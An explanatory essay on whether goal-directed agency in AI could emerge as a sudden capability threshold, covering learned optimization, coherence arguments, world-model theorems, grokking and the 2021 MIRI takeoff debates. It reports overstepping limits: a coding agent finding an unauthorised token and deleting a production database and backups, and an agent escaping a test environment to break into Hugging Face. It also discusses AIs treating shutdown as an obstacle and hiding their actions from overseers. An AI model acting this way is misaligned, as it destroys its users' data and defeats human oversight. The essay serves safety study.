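# Could coherent, goal-directed agency appear in AI as a sudden capability threshold?

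## What would it mean for agency to "click into place"?

In AI research, agency is a system's capacity to choose actions for their expected effects and to keep going when something gets in the way. Some researchers expect a trained system to shift from a large collection of separate problem-solving habits to a single general planner, and to become far more capable when it does. Others expect planning, persistence and breadth to build up gradually, skill by skill. This matters for safety because developers learn what a system might do largely by testing it and its predecessors, and those tests are much less useful for predicting the next system's behavior if it works in a different way.

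### From text predictor to agent

Most of the argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. The strengths of those connections, called weights, are numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training. Developers build a language model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, starting with pretraining. Over weeks or months, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which predicts each next fragment, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information about the world, because much of the text was about the world. It uses that information only to continue text, so if it is given the error log of a failing database, it will produce more error log.

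In reinforcement learning, the developer sets tasks, lets the model make many attempts at each, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. In one variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. The reward depends on the result, so success through a memorised trick counts as much as success through careful foresight. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce.

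The remaining ingredient is the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and control loop. The model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it and feeds the result back as text, and the model outputs the next command. A language model running in this loop is a language-model agent. The loop lets the model act through its text without any change to its weights.

### One job, two ways of doing it

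Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database from an old server to a new one.

The agent might move the customer records to the new server using heuristics, which are learned rules or habits that work in a limited range of situations. A well-trained agent has many that apply here, such as making a backup first, comparing row counts after copying a table, and pointing the website at the new server once the counts match. Finishing each step triggers the next. Or the agent might do the job as a general planner, a system that chooses actions in many domains by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal. The goal here is that every customer record ends up intact and reachable on the new server, and the planner makes a backup because it predicts that a failed copy could lose records without one. When nothing unusual happens, the planner and the bundle of heuristics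 issue the same commands in the same order, so nobody could tell from the logs which one did the job.

Flexibility doesn't establish agency either. *A Gears Level Model of Agency* describes a system that plays platform games in which the character's jump height varies between levels. The system can learn to test the jump at the start of each level and adjust all its movement habits to suit. But it is only filling in a value it already had a slot for, as a migration routine does with table names and server addresses. This isn't enough when the game assigns jumping and shooting to the same button in a level full of fragile vases. The old habits for jumping and shooting both lead to bad moves, and there are too many such combinations to memorise, so something in the system has to work out what the new action would do.

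Suppose the migration password is rejected halfway through the copy. A heuristic agent responds to "permission denied" out of habit, perhaps by retrying, looking for another credential, or stopping to ask. Any of these may happen to be right. A planner compares them by their consequences, taking into account that a half-finished copy drifts further from the live data with every new order. The planner can still be unsafe, because if its goal covers the records but not the company's rules on access, the best plan may well involve a password it was never meant to use.

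Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched through unrelated files and found an access token with broad permissions. A report in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), says the agent then tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which also erased the live database and its backups. The search for a token can be read as resourceful planning around an obstacle, or equally as a common programmer's habit of hunting for a credential that works, carried out without predicting what the deletion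 would destroy. The deletion itself fits the second reading better, but the log alone isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

Psychologists draw a similar line in humans between habits, which persist even when their outcome has lost its value, and goal-directed behaviour, which changes when the outcome does. From here on, goal-directedness means the degree to which behaviour is best explained and predicted by the pursuit of an outcome. To test for it, an experimenter alters the situation and checks whether the actions change as the supposed goal would require. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with controlled changes to an agent's environment. Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of goals across situations and over time. An agent that guards the customer records for hours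 and then deletes a database table to silence an error message is goal-directed for stretches but not very coherent.

Neither property is the same as skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a ratio:

(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of the model's skills − random score)

If an agent moves 60 tables when its separately tested skills would let it move 80, and random actions would move none, the ratio is 0.75. An agent with weak skills still scores 1 if it uses them fully. Everitt and colleagues had eight models build towers from at most five blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. Most scored below 1. Models that estimated a block's height well as a standalone task did much worse when it was part of a larger task, often because they took too few measurements.

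Those models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the gap they exposed still matters. It is the gap between a system's component skills and its effective capability, meaning what it can get done in the world. An agent can have every skill needed to migrate a database and still be unable to do it. The threshold view requires such a gap, since integration can only release abilities that are already there. But the tested models also differed from one another by degrees, as one would expect if integration comes gradually.

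### Mechanism, capability and surprise

"Agency clicks into place" can mean that the internal mechanism changes suddenly, that effective capability jumps, or that observers are surprised. People often conflate these, but each can happen without the others.

If only the mechanism clicked into place, the change could go unnoticed. A migration agent might acquire a working planner that governs one decision in a thousand while habits govern the rest, and its success rate would barely move. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, an essay that defends a sharp threshold, allows that the core of general intelligence could form somewhat before it has enough influence over the system to show in behaviour. The planner is hypothetical, but there is evidence that abrupt internal changes can be missed. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) breaks a model's overall prediction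 error down into the errors on individual examples and finds groups of examples on which the error drops at the same time. Each drop suggests that the model learned something quickly, but the drops come at different times for different groups, so the total error declines smoothly. Each one does bring a small gain on its own group of examples, so the finding establishes only that sudden change can happen without a jump in general ability.

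Capability can jump while the mechanism changes slowly or not at all. If an engineer gives an agent write access to the new server, an agent that could complete no migrations yesterday can complete them today with the same weights. A more instructive case is grokking, in which a network masters its training examples early and only much later, and rather abruptly, starts to get unseen examples right. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon memorized those pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then climbed to nearly 100%.

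Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method, which turns the numbers into rotations around a circle, and tracked it through training. The method developed steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped after the general method was in place, as the training procedure removed the memorised answers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes the delayed jump as the moment when existing structure becomes usable by the part of the network that produces the output. A sudden jump in performance is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change inside the network. It is unclear how far this finding from a one-layer network doing remainder sums applies to agents.

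Surprise can occur without either of the others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a 2021 debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year but can be measured only vaguely. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, even though the growth rate has stayed the same. A company that tries a migration agent once, sees it fail, and tries again two years later will be surprised in the same way, on a smaller scale.

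### Sudden compared with what?

The same change can be abrupt or gradual depending on whether we measure it over training steps, successive models or calendar time.

The sharpest jumps so far have been measured over training steps. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a family of programming puzzles in an invented syntax, which it had failed to solve even with 128 attempts per puzzle. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't work because the model produced none. So they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, or some 350,000 attempts at the study's default settings, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. A user who saw the model only before and after training couldn't tell that the gain was sudden. The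 learned strategies carried over to harder and recombined versions of familiar problems, but mostly failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Whether training produces such a cliff seems to depend heavily on the tasks. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a minimal network that can already perform each step of a problem and only has to learn to chain the steps. This is about as close as a solvable model gets to separate competences integrating. They found that the learning pattern depends on the ratio between the lengths of neighbouring problems in the training mix. If each level is only modestly longer than the last, success on one makes the next learnable and progress is smooth. If the levels are far apart, the same network's performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Huang and colleagues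 saw both patterns again when they trained models on multiplication with different mixtures of digit lengths. If this holds for agents, learning to chain skills could be either gradual or sudden, depending on the tasks the developer chooses.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the fullest statement on how capability changes across successive models. It assumes that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though it allows for surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. Its literature search found only a few tasks on which a model had gone from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling, and in both of its examples that step was a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude in scale, smooth progress can look like a series of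 jumps.

DeepMind's assumption expressly excludes calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow so fast that progress looks sudden in calendar time even though it is smooth relative to its inputs. Paul Christiano's test for a gradual transition, by contrast, uses only calendar time. World output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Researchers also tend to plot the time horizon of agents (how long a human would need for the tasks the agents can complete) against release dates. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By that measure, a 2007 advance in computer chess was a jump of a bit over five years.

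### The two views

According to the threshold view, separate competences combine into a general planner over a short stretch of progress, and effective capability jumps when they do. The view combines the mechanism claim with the capability claim, and the change could be either expected or surprising. "Progress" means training and the inputs to it, so rapid change in calendar time wouldn't be enough to confirm the view.

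In its strongest form, the view is that training has to supply each heuristic a system has, while a system that can form new concepts and build further concepts from them doesn't need training to supply each one. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* compares this difference to the one between a calculator and a programmable computer, where a system that falls just short lacks the property altogether. The essay adds that language models already have far more knowledge and habits than a minimal planner would need, and that the first planner to form inside one would have all of them available. A reader's comment under the essay shows how a smooth cause could still have a sharp effect. If every advance leads to r further advances, the total is proportional to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and grows without limit as r approaches 1.

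The piecemeal view holds that agency and generality accumulate through many separately acquired skills, without such a jump. Its best evidence is that mathematics, strategy games, fluent language and planning each once seemed to require a core of general intelligence, but each, as another commenter points out, turned out to be divisible into parts like any other technology. Defenders of this view can still accept that some properties are all-or-nothing. For example, very simple systems can qualify as universal computers while remaining useless for most purposes. Perhaps the threshold for general thought is similarly low and language models passed it some time ago, in which case only the slow improvement of everything else remains.

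Both sides agree that the parts of agency depend on one another, but they disagree about whether this makes agency emerge gradually or suddenly. DeepMind researchers argue that when one part improves quickly, the others become the bottleneck, so agency as a whole improves slowly. This is right as long as several parts are lacking. But if planning is the last missing part, and the others have developed without being used, we should expect a jump in agency once planning is added.

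## Why would training replace many heuristics with one planner?

Such a jump requires a planner to form, and the training procedure doesn't specify one. The algorithm that adjusts the weights responds only to scores, and heuristics can score well. Researchers who expect a planner anyway offer four arguments: that a planner is a simpler solution than thousands of rules, that only a system that acts as if it wants an outcome can finish long tasks, that inconsistent choices waste resources, and that broad competence requires a model of the world.

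### Search as the shorter solution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the standard account of how training could produce a planner that nobody designed. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on how a system works, however it behaves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. Most of the networks it produces do no searching of their own, like the bottle cap, but it could also produce one that does, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. A general planner would be a mesa-optimizer that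 searches through plans in many domains.

One reason training might favor a planner is that a search procedure is short to describe. Suppose a network has to output the path through one long maze. It could store every turn, but the list grows with the maze, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze stays fairly short. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions even when the developer adds no penalty for complexity, so a network trained on a single maze might learn to solve any maze.

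The other reason is variety, for which Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still in play. Training supplies P bits in total and has to prepare the network for N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Some of the bits, f(x), can go into building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. The rest go into heuristics and have to be divided among the N situations. In each situation the network can then apply

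(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

For example, suppose P is 1,000 and a search procedure that provides 10 bits in each situation takes 500 of it to build. With 10 situations, heuristics alone provide 100 bits in each, and building the search procedure would reduce this to 60. With 1,000 situations, heuristics alone provide only 1 bit in each, and building the search procedure would raise this to 10.5. So search becomes more useful as the training tasks become more varied.

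Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce search. Search is short to describe but slow to run, so any pressure to answer quickly favors heuristics worked out in advance. Developers in 2019 also typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favored heuristics too. But they noted that a network able to store and reuse intermediate results would have more time to search. Today's agents reason in writing and keep notes over hours of work, so the objection is much weaker now. However, some of their planning may happen in the notes and the scaffold's loop, so there may be no planner inside the weights.

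A harder objection to answer is that training might never find a planner, however good a complete one would be. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue reachability. Training changes the weights in small steps and keeps to paths on which performance mostly improves. A search procedure has to propose plans, predict their results and compare them, and a network that can do only one of these may gain nothing from it. Larger networks make this problem less likely because they can represent more algorithms, which gives training more paths to a planner. Predicting people may also help, because people plan. A network that predicts them well may need some way to reason about plans, which it could reuse to choose its own actions. This path is more plausible for language models than for a system that only plays games, because language models spend all of pretraining predicting text that is mostly by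 people.

Even if training produces search, that doesn't guarantee a stable goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search brings coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

### From long tasks to wanting

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues from the nature of the tasks instead. Suppose that during the database migration the password fails, then the disk fills up, then one table turns out to have an undocumented format. Developers can't supply a heuristic for every such surprise. If the agent still gets the records onto the new server, it must have resumed pursuing that outcome after each surprise. A system that pursued a different outcome after each obstacle wouldn't reliably reach the original one.

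Soares describes this turning back as wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about whether it feels like anything or resembles human desire inside. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at long tasks in a messy world without coming to want things in this sense. He adds that the system needn't want what its developers trained it to achieve. Humans evolved to want good meals and admiring friends, which used to lead to more descendants, but then they invented birth control. A system with the wrong target that is good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

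Soares concedes that wanting is a matter of degree, so an AI can be partly goal-oriented. Chess programs already steer the game toward checkmate whatever the opponent does. The argument therefore implies that the better a system is at long tasks, the more consistently it will steer toward particular outcomes. This consistency could increase gradually, without a sudden threshold.

In a comment under the essay, Paul Christiano objected that it mixes up two kinds of wanting. One is being good at working out which action would most increase X, and adapting to obstacles. A system like this gets its target from the prompt, so its operator can switch it from X to Y. The other is having goals that people can't control or test for. Arguments about AI risk depend on the second kind, and success at long tasks doesn't show that a system has it. Christiano also thought that Soares should already have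 changed his mind to some extent, because language models were getting better at long tasks without showing such goals. Christiano does expect more capable systems to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it.

Another commenter described how a long project could succeed even if nothing in it wants the long-term result. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and a person rates each hour of its work by how promising it looks. This training would favor actions that impress the rater, which isn't the same as making the AI want the project to succeed. Similarly, companies often complete plans that take years with employees who mainly want to satisfy their managers. A defender of Soares replied that a want supplied by a prompt is still a want, and that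 whether people can see and control it is a separate question. Both agreed that if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning on results, its goals might become harder to read or change. Developers have since moved much closer to training agents that way.

Christiano's objection seems right for the language model alone, since a model can help finish a long task without a lasting goal of its own. Soares's claim is more plausible for the whole system, including the prompt and the scaffold. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent got around obstacles much as Soares would expect, but it was pursuing a benchmark its operators had given it.

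### Money pumps and coherence

An agent could pursue each of its tasks persistently and still have goals that conflict across tasks. Coherence arguments are meant to show that a capable system would get rid of such conflicts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She gave 4 apples for each orange she bought, but accepted only 2 and then 3 for the oranges she sold. If she had consistently valued an orange at 3 apples, she would have refused the first two trades and kept her fruit. A series of trades that exploits someone's preferences in this way is called a money pump.

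The same argument applies to everything an agent cares about, not just fruit. If nobody can money-pump an agent, it chooses as though it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A highly capable AI wouldn't keep throwing resources away, so it should end up maximizing expected utility, which means having one consistent set of goals.

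In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah objects that this conclusion is empty because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For any system, we can write a function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system would do after each exact history and 0 to anything else. A robot that twitches on the floor maximizes a function like this. So does Alice, if she values making those three trades in that order. Knowing that an advanced AI will maximize some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do.

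The obvious reply is to limit what the utility can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth, considers values over the state of the world at some final time, so a preference about what happened along the way can't explain Alice's missing apples. But this assumes that the system cares about outcomes, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Training could make that assumption true. If a developer scores a migration agent on whether the records arrive, going around in circles will reduce its reward. This seems plausible, but then the pressure toward coherence comes mostly from the scoring, and its strength depends on what developers choose to score.

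Elliott Thornley goes further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and finds that none of the usually cited theorems proves that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid being money-pumped. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't involve losing money. One axiom, completeness, requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

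Thornley thinks advanced AI could easily violate this axiom. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. This appears to make them vulnerable, because they might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

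They can protect themselves by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg and the dollar for the album, they keep the album. This never makes them go against a preference, because they didn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this rule works against every pump of this type, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from them. The agent then loses nothing to these pumps, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

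Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the axioms with a money pump, but Thornley notes that the pumps for the other three assume completeness, so they don't help if completeness fails. If an agent with gaps in its preferences forgets what it has refused, it will accept a swap in either direction, and a clever trader can exploit it. But the coherence argument works only if there is a reason for training to favor complete preferences over a good memory and Thornley's rule, and the money pumps don't provide one.

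*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a weaker claim that survives much of this criticism. For example, an AI assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accept $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. Shah could write down a utility function that fits these choices. But if the assistant values money, gym access and better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, it is failing by its own standards. The assistant has a reason to fix this if it can change itself. So does its developer, and a more consistent competitor would have an advantage.

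The repaired assistant would probably have a more consistent version of the same preferences, rather than a new preference for odd sequences of gym deals. It would also waste less effort working against itself, so Grace expects it to be more goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and a system without anything like preferences might be subject to the pressure only through its makers and competitors.

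### What broad competence requires an agent to know

Any planner has to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model for making these predictions. Such agents therefore can't rely only on the approach the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended in 1991. He argued that intelligent behavior didn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model and a system can keep sensing and reacting to it.

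Their theorem is about an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random. Someone gives it goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If so, a person who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most

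√( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. For example, an experimenter could ask the agent to try the same copying command 100 times and let it choose beforehand whether success means more than 70 clean copies or 70 or fewer. A competent agent picks whichever outcome is more likely. The experimenter learns how often the command works by moving the cutoff and seeing where the agent's choice flips.

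Suppose a transition has a 50% chance, and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The error in the probability estimated from the agent's choices is then at most 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals and at most 0.075 for goals with 101. If an agent guarantees only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so for goals with 1,001 subgoals, the error is at most 0.071. Even unreliable success at very long goals therefore requires accurate knowledge of the environment. However, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is optimized only for the immediate result of its next action can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

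They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models. The average error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't see everything, and shows that agents don't need to be as general as the original theorem assumed. There are still exceptions. If every state looks the same to an agent, its best choices don't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from those choices.

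The theorem supports the threshold view less than its title might suggest. It shows that an agent's choices contain a model of its environment but, as Richens and colleagues note, not that the agent uses this model to plan. A gigantic table of heuristics with an entry for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, because it would contain such a model much as a complete set of train timetables contains a map of the railway. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a lasting goal of its own. The experimenter supplies every goal, and the agent pursues whichever one it gets, which is closer to Christiano's picture of a system that serves X today and Y tomorrow.

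### A jump, or only a direction?

Most of these arguments indicate which way training pushes but not how quickly the change comes. Soares allows for every degree of wanting, and Grace describes a pressure of unknown strength. One version of that pressure could act fast, if an agent noticed its own inconsistencies and could edit its preferences. But an agent that could do this well would already be a capable planner, so self-editing can't explain where the first planner comes from. The world-model theorem doesn't imply a jump either, because its bound on the error shrinks smoothly as goals get longer.

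Learned search is different, as the toy model shows. Suppose every bit of search takes the same 50 bits to build, so that 10 bits still take 500. Below 50 situations, the best network uses only heuristics, and above 50 it uses only search. At exactly 50, both provide 20 bits per situation, so performance on the training tasks doesn't jump. But in a new situation, for which it has learned no heuristics, the network goes from 0 bits to 20 as the number of training situations passes 50. This is close to what the threshold view predicts, and ordinary training scores wouldn't show it.

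Each additional bit of search could instead cost more than the last, with x bits costing 5x². Ten bits still cost 500, but the best network now has 1 bit of search for 10 situations, 5 for 50 and 10 for 100. Search replaces heuristics gradually, as the piecemeal view would predict. Hubinger and colleagues leave the cost function unspecified, and their argument works with either version. The toy model also compares the best networks for different sets of tasks, so a jump in the model wouldn't necessarily mean a jump during a single training run.

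Whether a planner appears suddenly during training depends more on how training can reach it. If a partly built search procedure is useless, performance will stay flat while the parts form, perhaps by chance or because they help with something else, and then rise quickly once they work together. But if partial search doesn't help, training could also fail to ever find a planner. Looking one step ahead can prevent some mistakes, though, and looking two steps ahead can prevent more. If training can improve search in steps like these, a planner can develop without a jump.

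A sudden threshold is still most plausible if planning develops last, after gradual improvements to a world model that can guide action toward any well-defined goal. This requires that search be useless until it is nearly complete, yet that training still be able to complete it.

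## What did the 2021 debates claim about a late-arriving core of general intelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects roughly this sequence, in which one late addition turns broad but limited AI into a general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that studies the risks of advanced AI, hosted online debates about this idea in September 2021 and later published the transcripts. His main opponents were Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models there. The language model they discussed most was OpenAI's GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but often failed at simple arithmetic.

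### Shallow breadth and a deep core

Ngo and Yudkowsky began by distinguishing shallow from deep ways of solving problems. Shallow patterns work on problems that resemble the training examples, and training can teach a network enormous numbers of them. An agent that has seen thousands of database migrations can probably manage another one this way. Deep thinking also works on unfamiliar problems, for which nobody can supply thousands of examples. In a later session of the debate, Yudkowsky said that deep thinking involves, among other things, giving up the assumptions behind your earlier questions, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out what to ask next and how to answer it.

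Yudkowsky's example was inventing nanotechnology, where real experiments are expensive and accurate simulations even more so. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could do a small part of that work, but it couldn't invent the new concepts the rest would require, or use them if it had them. GPT-3 covered far more subjects than AlphaFold, but he thought this was only because its training text covered them. In his debate with Christiano, he called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow" and rated it less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

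Yudkowsky's central claim was that general intelligence has a core, a fairly small set of mechanisms that makes deep thinking possible in many domains at once. He argued that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees despite a modest genetic difference, so there must be designs for which a small change brings a large, broad gain. AI developers might find one before shallow systems had transformed the economy. He also thought that a system able to invent nanotechnology would notice that humans and the system itself exist. So the core would provide much of what a general planner needs to act in the world, as well as better answers to technical questions.

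Ngo asked what the core was. Yudkowsky had specific ideas but wouldn't share them, because a correct description would help developers build it and an incorrect one would prove nothing. Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any particular predictions. Without a description of the mechanism to assess, Ngo tried to find out where its effects would start.

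Ngo pointed out that, on Yudkowsky's account, people of low intelligence have the core even though they contribute nothing to science. If AI without the core could become better at research than they are but never match Einstein, the limit of shallow learning would fall in the narrow gap between two people with almost the same brain design, which would be a surprising coincidence. Yudkowsky replied that the limit probably lies below the less intelligent person. Ngo noticed that this was a real prediction, since it ruled out a long period in which AI without the core did useful science.

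Ngo and Yudkowsky had more trouble finding a test of the theory. Ngo suggested giving someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison wasn't fair because GPT-3 had learned from huge numbers of online arguments. He also said that rearranging sentences about economics isn't science. Even a future model that could argue as well as an economics professor might only be repeating arguments it had read. That is possible, but it means almost nothing a model says in conversation could count against the theory.

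The discussion of nanotechnology did make Ngo more sympathetic to the idea of a sharp jump. It also made him expect general intelligence to take longer, which would give people more time to do interesting things with narrow AI.

### Do slightly worse systems come first?

Christiano had set out the opposing case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky went through it passage by passage. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that AI will already have transformed the world. This is the reasoning behind his test, in which a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year and the one-year doubling requires 100%, compared with around 3% in recent years. In a later comment, Christiano put the chance of a one-year doubling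 with no earlier four-year doubling at about 30%, and the chance of a world as extreme as Yudkowsky's at 10–20%.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary until AI suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that every breakthrough has precursors, but not that their effects are proportionate. He thought Christiano's essay relied throughout on the false intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. His counterexample was the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but was not yet useful. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

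This inference can fail in several ways. A system with 19 of 20 key insights may not have 95% of the ability, because the last insight may be what makes the others work together. The world can also have thresholds. For example, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything. And if AI can improve its own design, a small advantage can grow into a large one.

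Christiano replied that he had no strong view about precursors with 90% of the technology. His claim was about performance. He thought earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive system, only more slowly or less well. For example, if one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month. This is a better claim than the one Yudkowsky attacked, and the Bitcoin example doesn't refute it. But it assumes that performance on the decisive task rises gradually, and Yudkowsky's first objection is a reason to doubt that.

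Christiano had two further reasons to expect gradual progress. The first was that developers optimize directly for usefulness. Evolution didn't, so a large gain in usefulness could go unrealized until humans happened to evolve. The second was that if generality is very useful, developers will accept a slow and expensive version of it as soon as they can get one. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the first general system would be weaker than a human, but he didn't see why it would stay weak for years once its developers gave it a hundred times more computing power.

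The other reason is that when many well-funded, competing teams work on a problem, they find the easy improvements early, and later ones tend to be small. Large jumps happen mostly where few people have been trying. Yudkowsky responded by citing AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after forecasters had given it only a 20% chance.

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to this case a week later, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy. Christiano measured the jump in Elo points, which rate a player's strength from game results. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. DeepMind's best version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years ahead of trend, up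 from his initial five or six. He still thought the jump was weak evidence about general AI, because hardly anyone had put serious money into Go before DeepMind, whereas he expected trillions of dollars of investment in the technology that led to general AI.

This explanation depends on how broadly we define a field. Few people were building Go programs, but companies were spending billions on better software. Similarly, general AI could come from an odd prototype at the edge of an industry that spends trillions on something slightly different. Christiano's argument is strongest if general AI comes from the approach most of the industry is already pursuing.

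Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a more basic objection in Christiano and colleagues' later discussion of prototypes. He argued that whether some reachable algorithm can do science as well as a human, without enormous computing power, is a fact about the physical world and doesn't depend on how much impact past inventions had when they were new. Rohin Shah agreed that nuclear weapons had been such a case, but said people had a specific reason to expect a jump there because the weapons used entirely new physics. He saw no comparable reason in AI. The obvious candidate would have been Yudkowsky's core, but Yudkowsky hadn't described it.

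### Where the threshold would be

Cotra put the disagreement most clearly, as a question about how long a given AI system would take to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. A system like GPT-3 would never get there, because it would go on producing web pages. At some point, a system would be able to do it in a finite time. Yudkowsky expected the first such time to be short. Christiano expected it to be very long and then to shrink, perhaps by half each year, so humans would go on improving AI faster than AI could improve itself until the two rates crossed. Progress might double every year until AI took over the work, then double again in six months, and again in three. Christiano agreed that this question was probably the main point of disagreement.

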